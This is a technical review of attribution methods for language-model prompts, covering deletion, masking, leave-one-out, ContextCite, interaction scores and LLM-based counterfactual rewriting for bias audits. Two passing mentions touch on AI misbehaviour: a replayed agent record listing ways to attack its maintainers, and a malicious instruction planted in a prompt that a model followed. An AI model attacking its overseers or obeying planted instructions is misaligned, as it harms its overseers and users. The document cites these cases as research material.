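Outside researchers usually can't retrain a finished large model on prompts with deleted text, and the developer would have to pay for another round of training. The retrained model would also be different, so its importance scores might not apply to the model in use. Many prompts also have no correct answer once most of the text is missing. For example, training a loan model to approve an application with no income line would teach it to guess.

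Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust its output scores with a small linear formula, fitted so that answers on blanked text match those on intact text. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with medical exam questions, as well as on image and tabular models, and report that it often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. The method requires the score for each possible answer, which some commercial models don't provide. Because the formula is fitted to recover the original answer even when the blanked words were the reason for it, it may also remove some of those words' real effect along with the bias.

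### Instruction-tuned models

BERT saw mask tokens throughout its original training, which may be why masking worked well for Hase and colleagues, but chat models learn mainly by continuing ordinary text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared removal methods on Gemma-2b-instruct, a small model tuned to follow instructions. They took sentences from film reviews, ranked the words with an importance method, and removed the top 10% to 50%. They also trained three separate editor models to fill the gaps with text meant to reverse Gemma's answer.

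They counted an edited sentence as off-distribution if Gemma found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three ways of ranking the words and, in the last row, all three editors:

| Method | Share of edited sentences judged off-distribution |
|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 93–99% |
| Attention blocked | 63–81% |
| Words cut | 20–81% |
| Gaps filled by an editor | 1–11% |

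The top two rows don't show how much the answers were distorted. A placeholder that the model almost never sees in ordinary text is itself very unlikely, so a sentence full of them will nearly always fail. A second comparison gives better evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked several importance methods by how few words had to change before Gemma's answer flipped. The three editors produced similar rankings, while the other removal methods agreed poorly with them and with one another. A conclusion about which words matter would then depend on an arbitrary choice of placeholder.

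With a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, all the removal methods produced fairly similar rankings, and at most 2.3% of the edited sentences counted as off-distribution for each method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to damaged text. The similar rankings make this conclusion more convincing. The low percentages alone would be weak support, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognising unusual text.

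The editors were trained to write towards the opposite answer, so they add new evidence as well as removing the old. If an editor changes "a moving film" to "a tedious film" and the label flips, adding "tedious" may have contributed more than removing "moving". These edits work for finding the smallest change that flips a decision, but they overstate the effect of removing the original word alone.

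More recent tests also find that the removal method matters. *ICE* (2026) reports gaps of up to 44 percentage points between removal methods on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the supposedly important words did worse than randomly chosen ones. Replacing the removed words with text from similar examples avoids some of the damage but may leave part of the signal in place, which would make real effects look too small. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses mask tokens as the standard choice for text. It rejects zero and average values because they can feed the model artificial information.

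Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *OmniTrace* how much masking can damage a prompt. They gave models a question with 15 passages and images, kept the model's answer fixed, and measured how much its log-probability fell when they hid one passage at random. Replacing every token in the passage with the same average embedding lowered it by 1.70 nats per answer token, whichever passage they hid, which cuts the typical probability of each answer token to about 18% of its former value. Replacing the tokens with blanks lowered it by 0.03 nats, which leaves about 97%. Yan and colleagues rightly discarded the average embeddings, since nearly all of that drop came from damage to the prompt.

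All these results come from fairly small open models. Broken text may affect larger ones less, but *ICE* does not test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Checking a removal

A researcher can compare the likelihood of each edited prompt with the likelihoods of the originals, and flag any edit that is less likely than almost all of them. The likelihoods come from the model under study, or from another model if its probabilities aren't available. This catches placeholders and broken grammar, but it misses edits that reverse the meaning and still read normally, such as "The applicant has missed a payment". It can also miss a garbled sentence in a long prompt, because one sentence hardly changes the average likelihood. The check can also reject sound edits that describe an unusual person.

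Researchers can also repeat the measurement with several removal methods. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, cut tokens, masked them and blocked attention to them, then averaged the results. Reporting the three separately is better, because an average hides disagreement. If a feature matters under one method and not under another, the result isn't yet reliable. Agreement is less conclusive, since all the methods might damage the prompt in a similar way. Disagreement can have a harmless cause, as with "never", which scores close to zero under averaging because it is easy to guess.

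The most direct check is to remove something irrelevant in the same way. Suppose a model approves an application 80% of the time, 60% with the sentence about religion masked, and 65% with an equally long sentence about office opening hours masked. Masking itself then accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point drop, and religion for about five. This estimate assumes that masking does equal damage in both places. Sridhar and colleagues found that missingness bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed, so the control should remove the same amount of text. It should also remove it in the same pattern, because ten scattered blanks break more sentences than one block of ten.

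Yan and colleagues use this kind of control throughout. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the passage or image that their method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.314 nats per token, against 0.031 for a random one. For MiniCPM-o 4.5 the figures were 0.145 and 0.078, so hiding a random item produced more than half the effect of hiding the top-ranked one. About 19% of the items in this dataset contain evidence for the answer, so a randomly chosen item is sometimes relevant, which makes the control too strict. Choosing irrelevant text by hand avoids this problem, but the model may use details that a person would dismiss.

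### Whole passages, documents and tool outputs

Removing a whole passage is safer than removing a word because the remaining sentences stay intact. Models often see prompts with and without attached documents, so a question with four documents instead of five is still a prompt somebody might have sent, which is rarely true of a sentence with a missing word. Removing a passage also hides its content better, because a model can often infer a missing word from its neighbours, while a page of text is much harder to reconstruct from the rest of the prompt.

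Deleting text still changes the prompt's length and order. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, warn that changing the number or position of tokens can have an effect of its own. Replacing the text with blank tokens of equal length, as Yan and colleagues do, keeps everything else in place but makes the prompt less natural. Plain deletion is probably better for a document at the end of a list, but both methods are worth trying for one in the middle.

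Deleting text causes more trouble when the rest of the prompt refers to it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages and tells a model to answer only from them. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages, about six points more than with the retrieved ones. With three true but off-topic passages instead, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, so its accuracy was zero. The retrieved passages therefore appeared to lower accuracy by about six points or raise it by about 78, depending on what replaced them. The results differ because "answer only from the context" makes no sense without a context, so removing the passages also meant changing the instruction. A fairer test would use an instruction that suits both versions, such as "use the passages below if there are any".

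*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that removal tests don't suit large language models, because a model may ignore the input and answer from its own knowledge. A removal test can still measure influence in that case, since the answer doesn't depend on the input, but the objection has more force when someone wants to know where an answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a passage can distinguish answers taken from the passage from answers the model already knew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. The paper attributes these results to deletion withdrawing support from every possible answer at once. Changing a date in the passage, for example from 1912 to 1921, and checking whether the answer changes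 to match would show more directly whether the model used the passage or its own knowledge.

In an agent's record, a tool output usually follows a request for it. Deleting only the output leaves a request with no reply, which the model may treat as a failure, so the request should go too. Replacing the output with "no results found" keeps the format but tells the model something false. Later messages may also repeat what the tool returned. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, for example, the edited summary still listed ways to attack the maintainers. It is safest to cut the record just before the request and let the model continue from there without the tool. This takes more compute than deleting a block of text, and the new continuation will differ in other ways too, so estimating the effect requires several runs both with and without the tool.

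Resampling matters most when the removed text is the model's own reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had smaller and less stable effects on its decisions than passages that the model had generated and the researchers had selected. A model may also restate a deleted step a few sentences later, so the researchers count how many resamples it takes to remove the content completely, and only then measure the effect on the answer.

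## Testing many deletions at a feasible cost

Finding the leave-one-out value of every part of an n-part prompt takes n + 1 runs, one on the full prompt and one with each part deleted. Testing every combination of parts takes 2ⁿ runs.

Suppose a model answers a question from 200 retrieved passages of 100 tokens each. Deleting each passage in turn takes 200 extra runs on 199 passages each, which comes to about four million tokens, compared with 20,000 for the original prompt. Doubling the number of passages doubles both the number of runs and the length of each run, so the total number of tokens quadruples. Deleting every pair of passages takes 19,900 runs, and deleting every set of three takes about 1.3 million. Testing every combination is impossible because it would take 2²⁰⁰ runs, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

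The cost also depends on how the researcher measures the answer. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can hold the original answer fixed and calculate how likely it is after each deletion. The leave-one-out value of part i is then

log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without part i).

This takes one pass through the model per deletion and has no sampling noise. If the provider returns only text, the researcher has to sample several answers to each version. Sampling ten answers each would turn 200 runs into 2,000.

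### Cheaper leave-one-out values

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for models whose weights are public. One is to reuse earlier computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal results for one passage don't depend on later passages. When a researcher deletes passage 150 of 200, the model can reuse the stored results for the first 149 and only has to process passages 151 to 200 again. Averaged over all positions, this halves the work. In practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster and changed the values only by rounding errors.

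Another shortcut is to test groups of passages before testing their members. The researcher could divide the 200 passages into 20 groups of ten and delete one group at a time. They would then keep only the two groups with the largest effects in the prompt and delete those 20 passages one at a time. The model would process 4,180 passages, compared with 39,800 if each of the 200 passages were deleted separately from the full prompt. This works if deleting a group has about the same effect as the sum of its members' separate effects. Liu and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The correlation between each paragraph's value and the sum of its sentences' values was 0.97. But a group would look irrelevant if one passage in it made the answer more likely and another made it less likely by the same amount.

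A smaller model from the same family can also stand in for the large one, calculating how likely the large model's answer is after each deletion. The large model can then recheck only the parts that the small one ranks highest. On HotpotQA, the values from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the values from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The 8-billion model's top ten sentences included 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's results.

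This agreement may not extend to audits for bias. Any model that answers a HotpotQA question from the text has to use roughly the same sentences, but an applicant's religion may affect a small model's decision differently from a large model's. Rechecking wouldn't help if the small model had ranked the sentence about religion near the bottom.

Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out deletion on the same large model. Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speedup lowered mean average precision by only 10%. In that comparison, mean average precision measured how near the top of the ranking the method placed sentences that human annotators had marked as important. The shortcuts agreed less well with the large model's own leave-one-out values, which matter more for finding out what drives the model. The test prompts were also fairly short,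 with 38 to 50 parts on average. The researchers shortened or left out longer documents because exact deletion would have been impractical, so it is unclear how accurate the shortcuts are on long prompts, where they would be most useful.

### Deleting random subsets

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes many parts at once. Each run keeps a random selection of about half the parts and records the probability of the original answer. The method then fits a formula that predicts this probability from which parts are present. Each part's weight in the formula is its score.

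The formula is a sum of weights, so its result can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore convert each probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before fitting. They fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits prompts where only a few parts matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that LASSO can also work with fewer runs than there are parts.

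Here is an invented example with five passages and four runs:

| Run | Passages kept | Probability of the original answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, E | 90% | +2.2 |
| 2 | A, B | 10% | −2.2 |
| 3 | B, C, D | 90% | +2.2 |
| 4 | D, E | 10% | −2.2 |

The answer is likely whenever C is present. A formula with a constant of −2.2, a weight of 4.4 for C and zero for the rest fits all four runs, but others fit equally well. Every run contains exactly one of A and D, so raising both of their weights by 3 and lowering the constant by 3 changes none of the predictions. LASSO selects the version with zeros because its weights are smaller, although the penalty also pulls C's weight slightly below 4.4. If A and D did matter equally, the researcher would need more runs to detect it.

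In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. With 200 passages, 32 runs on half the passages each would process about 3,200 passages, roughly a twelfth of the work of direct deletion, though 32 runs might be too few if many passages matter. The method is good at finding strong cues. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the text and the model followed it, the method gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

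They also report that ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat exact leave-one-out deletion and several methods that need less computation on three datasets. One of their two tests measured how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting random subsets, which is what the formula was fitted to do. Liu and colleagues instead used exact leave-one-out values as the standard, and found that their shortcuts matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. Each test favours the method that estimates the quantity used as its standard, much like the word-replacement tests that Pham and colleagues criticised.

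A leave-one-out value measures a part's effect when everything else is present, while a ContextCite score is closer to the part's average effect when about half of the rest is missing. The leave-one-out value is more relevant to the prompt somebody sent, and deleting half the text is more likely than deleting one part to produce an off-distribution input.

### A guarantee that does not depend on prompt length

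Neither method guarantees how accurate its scores are. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for leave-one-out values in models that meet a condition called stability.

They replace deletion with a dial for each token. When the dial for token i is at wᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, every layer of the model multiplies its attention to that token by 1 − wᵢ and rescales the total. At 0 the token has its normal influence, and at 1 the effect is the same as blocking attention to it. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the original answer at a given setting of all the dials. Because φ changes smoothly, it can be written as a Taylor series around the full prompt:

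φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

Turning only dial i to 1 changes φ by aᵢ + bᵢᵢ plus higher-order terms, and this sum is the token's leave-one-out value with the sign reversed. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives every aᵢ using a small multiple of the compute for one run. But aᵢ describes the effect of turning the dial slightly, and a full deletion can have a very different effect, so the higher-order terms are needed too. There are too many to calculate directly, since a prompt of 20,000 tokens has 400 million second-order coefficients.

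The algorithm therefore changes all the dials at once in random proportions and calculates how the gradient changes. For each token, the result combines bᵢᵢ with the token's interactions with all the other tokens. Over many random draws, the interactions average out, leaving an estimate of bᵢᵢ. The same draws also provide estimates of the higher-order terms.

The stability condition limits the size of these terms. For each order r, let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of all coefficients of that order. The condition is that

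‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

for every positive B, where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. The coefficients then shrink so fast that the algorithm can ignore all but the first few orders. The condition also caps the total strength of the interactions, however many tokens the prompt contains.

This cap is the reason that the number of calls doesn't depend on prompt length. If ε is the permitted error, only about 1/ε tokens can have interactions strong enough to make their estimates very noisy. The algorithm identifies these tokens from the random draws and deletes each one individually. The estimates for all other tokens are less noisy, so roughly 1/ε draws are enough for all of them together. A more careful calculation gives a number of calls proportional to

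√log(1/ε) / ε.

Leaving out the constant, this is about 15 calls for an error of 0.1 and about 215 for an error of 0.01, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. An adapted version of an earlier method, which does not use the gradient in this way, would need a number of calls proportional to log(n)/ε², with some smaller factors.

The constant is large, though. With the proof's settings, keeping every error below one sixteenth of α(4) with 99% probability requires about 19,500 calls. The guarantee would save nothing on a prompt with fewer tokens than that, and each call takes more compute than an ordinary run because it computes several orders of derivatives. Proofs like this often overstate what a method needs in practice.

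Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any algorithm that can request only the model's output, the gradient and the derivatives of the gradient in chosen directions needs at least as many calls, up to a constant factor. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, whose leave-one-out values lie on the diagonal of a matrix. Each request reveals only the product of that matrix with one or two chosen vectors. An algorithm that used the model's internal structure in some other way might still do better.

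The experiment used only Llama-3.2-1B, one question and 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The researchers measured that passage's effect exactly, by deleting it, then kept it in the prompt while they estimated the others' effects with eight random draws per trial. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they checked, as stability requires, but this is weak evidence that they would shrink for other prompts, particularly those in which several passages matter. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that deleting all 12 passages directly may be faster. The method also needs gradients, so outside researchers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

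### When two passages state the same fact

Repeated information can hide a passage's influence even from an exact leave-one-out calculation, as in Mueller's example of the two rocks. Suppose that passages A and B state the same fact, and that the model gives its original answer with these invented probabilities:

| Passages present | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
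| A only | 95% |
| B only | 95% |
| Neither | 20% |

Both leave-one-out values are zero, yet deleting both passages lowers the probability by 75 percentage points.

Random deletion handles this better. B is missing from about half the runs, and in those runs A raises the probability by 75 points, so A's average effect is 37.5 points, and so is B's. But a simple sum of weights describes the model badly. Fitted directly to these probabilities, it would predict 39% with neither passage and an impossible 114% with both. The scores also shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. If five passages state the fact, each matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one run out of 16, so its average effect is less than five points.

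Leave-one-out instead overstates the passages' combined effect if the answer needs a different fact from each passage. Suppose the answer's probability is 95% with both passages and 20% otherwise. Deleting either passage lowers the probability by 75 points, so the leave-one-out values add up to 150, although deleting both passages also lowers it by only 75.

Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long PDF files with text, tables and charts. In about 20% of the questions in its main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked location. The true share may be nearer a third, because human reviewers found copies that the original annotation had missed. For financial reports, the share was 54% across the paper's two samples.

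They then masked the marked location and checked whether four models still answered correctly. When the fact appeared elsewhere in the input, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 11% to 33% when the researchers had found no copy. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first mask but became wrong once the researchers had masked every known copy. Each of these figures is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect is large and appeared in all four models. Copies also caused trouble for ContextCite, which, in tests with one of the models, ranked the marked passage 13th on average when a copy was present and about third when there was none.

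Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before calculating leave-one-out values. This makes the values easier to interpret, but they then apply to a different prompt from the one the model answered. It seems better to keep the original prompt and delete all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact, search for passages that might repeat it, and check each one. Masking the copies it found achieved 78% of the effect of masking every annotated copy, although the search missed close to half of the pages with copies.

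Masking every passage that contained the same number or phrase removed at least as many of the answers as the checked search did, but it hid three times as much of the document. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of questions about facts without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked search. Both methods show whether the model's answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

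### Searching for sets of passages

A researcher who doesn't know which passages overlap has to search for sets that matter together. Testing every combination is usually infeasible, since there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five passages from 200. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an optimisation problem and uses a partly random search to find a small combination of prompt parts that jointly influences the whole response. This search can miss the right set, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists.

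Goethals and colleagues search more systematically for their prompt-counterfactual explanations. Their algorithm first masks each part alone and records every part whose masking moves the output's score across the chosen threshold. It then masks combinations of the remaining parts, trying smaller sets first and, among sets of equal size, those whose parts had the largest effects alone. It skips any set that contains an explanation already found, and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

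The explanations averaged just over one word for political leaning and toxicity, and just over two sentences for the sentiment of stories. In one story prompt about dog ownership, masking two sentences together reduced the average negativity of the output from 0.96 to zero. The search would find passages A and B in the earlier example, because it tests pairs after single passages fail. But neither passage has an effect alone, so the search would test them together no earlier than a pair of irrelevant passages. With 200 passages and ten answers per test, checking every pair would take 199,000 answers.

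Running this many tests also produces false alarms. Suppose a model writes right-leaning stories 80% of the time, and a pair counts as an explanation if fewer than five of ten stories lean right after masking. An irrelevant pair would pass by chance about 0.6% of the time, so there would be about 127 false explanations among 19,900 pairs. Any set that passes therefore needs a second test with new answers. Goethals and colleagues checked whether the words they found mattered in other headlines. One model wrote right-leaning stories for 49.8% of new headlines chosen because they contained many of these words, and for 38.3% of randomly chosen headlines. This supports the list of words as a whole but doesn't confirm each explanation.

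Other methods measure the interaction between parts directly. For two passages, the interaction is

f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither),

where f is the probability of the original answer. It is −75 points when the passages repeat the same fact and +75 when the answer needs both. Zero means that their effects simply add up.

According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier method for calculating several kinds of interaction score works only up to about 20 parts, while a method called SPEX can handle about 1,000. *SPEX* (2025) explains that the method avoids listing every possible interaction by assuming that only a few are important, much as ContextCite assumes that only a few parts are. In one text of 128 sentences, which has more than 340,000 possible sets of three, SPEX ranked the three sentences that people had marked as relevant as the strongest three-way interaction. On long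 inputs, it also predicted the effect of deletions better than methods that score each part separately. SPEX could still miss interactions when many parts of a prompt have small joint effects.

Shapley values are a compromise between scoring passages singly and measuring their interactions. A passage's Shapley value is its average effect across every order in which the passages could be added one at a time. The values always add up to the total effect, so repeating a fact lowers each copy's score without erasing the total. If the fact is worth 75 points, two copies get 37.5 each and five get 15 each. Calculating the values exactly requires running the model on every combination of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for a small number of documents, and that documents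 retrieved for the same question often overlap.

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation. The lengths are rough guides.

| Access to the model | Length of prompt | Accuracy needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Up to about 20 parts | Reliable effects for single parts and pairs | Delete each part and each of the 190 pairs, with repeated runs |
| Text answers only | Hundreds of parts | The few parts with large effects | Delete groups, then the members of the groups that matter |
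| Probability of a given answer | Up to about 50 parts | Exact leave-one-out values | Delete each part once |
| Probability of a given answer | Hundreds of parts | A good ranking | ContextCite, with 32 to 256 random deletions |
| Probability of a given answer | Up to about 1,000 parts | Joint effects as well as single ones | SPEX |
| Public weights | Hundreds of parts, many prompts | A good ranking at very low cost | AttriBoT, with the large model rechecking the top results |
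| Public weights and gradients | Tens of thousands of tokens or more | A proven limit on the error, if stability holds | The sketching algorithm of Liaw and colleagues, still experimental |
| Any | Any length, with repeated facts | Whether the answer depends on a particular fact | Find all copies of the fact and delete them together |

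## Having a language model rewrite the prompt

Deleting or swapping words works badly when a feature shows in many places or in no particular word. Tone is one example, as is a religion that a reader can infer only from the week a shop closes. For such features, researchers give the text to a second language model, the rewriter, and ask for a version with a different value of the feature. The result usually reads well, which avoids most of the problems caused by broken text, but it is hard to find out what else the rewriter changed.

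Take an invented letter that accompanies a loan application: "I have run a grocery in Leicester since 2015. On Sundays I cook at the temple. We closed for a week at Diwali, so October takings were £2,000 down. I have never mised a rent payment." A researcher who wants to know whether religion affects the decision could proceed like this:

1. Name the feature and its new value, here religion, from Hindu to Christian.
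2. List what must stay the same, such as the business, dates, sums, length, tone and spelling mistakes.
3. Find every phrase that indicates the feature, here "at the temple" and "at Diwali".
4. Have the rewriter change those phrases and copy everything else.
5. Check that the new letter conveys the new value and that everything on the list is intact.

A language model told only to make the applicant Christian might move the closure from Diwali to Christmas, and the lost takings from October to December. The grocer would then have closed in the busiest week of the year and lost only £2,000, which might sway a loan officer more than the religion does. Writing "We closed for a week for a church festival" would keep the closure in October, though "church festival" is less specific than "Diwali".

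Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, specify their edits in much the same way. They study which superficial features sway panels of language models that grade text. For each kind of edit, they define the attribute and span of text to change, a rule for changing it, and constraints on what to preserve. An edit for concision, for example, removes redundancy but keeps the claims, sentiment and numbers. A program then checks the constraints and discards any pairs that violate them.

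The wording of the instruction partly defines the feature. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" mean different things. They arrived at their own instructions by trial and error. The rewriter often answered texts phrased as questions, so they had to add an instruction not to. Some features also make no sense for some texts. When asked to vary the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter eventually described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". It is better to leave such texts out and report the exclusion, because the result then covers only texts in which the feature can vary.

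### Confounders and mediators

What belongs on the list of things to keep depends on the question. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, derive the list from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. In one of their examples, a model reads a patient's message and suggests a diagnosis, and the feature is the severity of the cough:

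```
disease 1 → cough, lack of taste
disease 2 → sore throat
cough     → sore throat
cough, lack of taste, sore throat → message → suggested diagnosis
```

Patients with a bad cough often lose their sense of taste, because disease 1 causes both. The cough does not cause the loss of taste, which is therefore a confounder, meaning that it varies with the feature being tested (the cough) and separately affects the answer. If the rewriter weakens the cough and also drops the loss of taste, either change could explain a new diagnosis, so the instruction has to tell the rewriter to leave the loss of taste unchanged.

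A severe cough can cause a sore throat, which makes the sore throat a mediator, a step on the path from the feature to the answer. Holding it fixed gives the direct effect of the cough, while letting it change as it would in a real patient gives the total effect. For the direct effect, Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep the sore throat and the loss of taste. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. In one of the two sample rewrites for the total effect, the throat stayed about as sore as before, and in the other it was only slightly sore.

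Either rewrite is plausible, but an estimate of the total effect has to weight them by how often each outcome occurs in real patients. Suppose that weakening the cough lowers the probability of a diagnosis by 10 percentage points if the sore throat stays and by 40 if it goes. If the sore throat would go in 30% of real patients, the total effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 points. A rewriter that removes the sore throat half the time would give an estimate of 25 points. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the rewrites to match the real frequencies, which requires knowing those frequencies.

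In an audit for discrimination, the choice between the two effects is partly moral. Women take career breaks to care for children more often than men do. An auditor who changes a job applicant's gender but keeps the career break tests whether the model treats a man and a woman with the same history differently. If the auditor lets the break change too, the measured effect also includes any penalty for career breaks, which falls mostly on women. Both figures are useful, but they should be reported under different names.

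To test rewriting, Gat and colleagues used restaurant reviews that people had edited, for example to turn good service into bad. They compared how far the human edit and an automatic edit each shifted a model's predicted star rating. They also tried matching, which searches a collection for a real review that already has the target value, such as bad service, and is otherwise similar. The figures below average three measures of error over 24 kinds of edit and five rating models. Zero means perfect agreement with the human edits.

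| Source of the second text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the other value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting clearly did better than matching, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging several rewrites helped every method, and it takes little extra compute when the texts are short.

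Human edits are an imperfect standard, because nobody knows what the reviewer would have written after bad service. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses datasets in which the answer follows from explicit rules. For a job applicant, for example, the rules set each feature from its causes plus random noise, and a language model writes the CV from those features, a template and a persona. To produce the counterfactual, the researchers change one feature, update the features that depend on it, keep the noise, template and persona the same, and have the model write the CV again. Against these counterfactuals, a form of matching performed best overall, reversing the earlier ranking.

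A likely reason is that a rewriter makes local edits to the text it receives, as a human editor does, while the rules also change everything the feature affects. But the new standard is also imperfect, because a small change to a model's instructions can alter its wording throughout, even at temperature zero, so the two CVs may differ in ways unrelated to the feature. The good scores in the table above are best read as agreement with careful human editors, which is what most audits need.

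### Editors that aim to flip the answer

Before chat models could do this well, researchers trained special models to edit text. MiCE, by Ross and colleagues (2021), edited text to change a classifier's prediction to a chosen alternative. Polyjuice, by Wu and colleagues (2021), was a version of GPT-2 that let the user choose the type of edit. *FITCF*, by Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), reports that Polyjuice's edits changed the label of 18.6% of news articles and 29.0% of sentences from film reviews. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, given only a prompt, changed the label of more than 90% of both.

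FitCF, by Wang and colleagues, adds a list of important words and a set of checked example rewrites to a plain prompt. An earlier method asked the rewriter itself to name the important words, but for 64.5% of the news articles, Llama 3 listed at least one word that was not in the text. FitCF instead takes the words from a small BERT classifier, using standard methods that score each word's influence. The rewriter then edits a varied sample of texts, and the edits that change BERT's label become examples in the prompt for the final rewrite.

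The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-72B on news topics. With the earlier method, 21.5% of its edits changed the label, compared with 39% to 77% for FitCF, depending on how the researchers scored the words. Cutting the worked examples from ten to five reduced FitCF's rate to between 14% and 18%. Leaving out the important words or the check on the examples lowered it less. The edits behind the 77% figure changed almost as many words as the original articles contained, which makes that result less impressive. In the other three set-ups, which reached 39% to 45%, the edits changed about a third as many words as the articles contained.

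Worked examples should help with any rewrite. The check on the label suits a search for edits that flip the answer, but not a measurement of a feature's influence. Suppose religion decides four loan applications in a hundred. An editor that keeps only successful flips will discard most of the other 96, and one that keeps trying until the decision flips will eventually change the applicant's income. Step five should instead check whether the religion changed, regardless of the decision.

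A seemingly simpler method is to ask the model under study which change would have reversed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three prediction tasks with two to four features each. One task was to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that actually reversed each decision.

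When asked simply for a change that would reverse the decision, seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, nearly always gave one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. On the three tasks, o3's changes overshot the smallest sufficient one by 16%, 42% and 50% of the range of the data. To push a house above the threshold, it proposed the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models often made edits too small to reverse the decision. On the task of predicting income, the share that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

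Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. Unstable decisions explain few of them, since 91.4% of the failed edits retested with Llama 3.3 70B failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, because o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates when asked. But 30 samples of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model contained no attempt to predict the model's own decision, and often described the decision as if some other model would make it. Telling the model to predict its own decisions raised the share of successful edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

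Larger models do better at a looser version of the task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This is compatible with the earlier failure, since a model can reverse its verdict on a film review by writing a plainly hostile one, without identifying the point at which its verdict changes. The study measured how close the edits were to the original, but not how far they exceeded the smallest sufficient edit.

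They also found that when models first named the reasons for their prediction, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but changed the prediction less often. This result isn't a reason to skip locating the evidence in step three, because the rewriter there looks for phrases that indicate a religion, which anyone can find in the letter. The researcher learns the decision by running the model.

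### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

A language model asked to change the religion in the grocer's letter will probably also correct "mised", even if the instructions forbid it. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of changing the religion and the spelling. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite text for a study of reward models, it corrected typos nearly every time, whatever else they had asked it to change.

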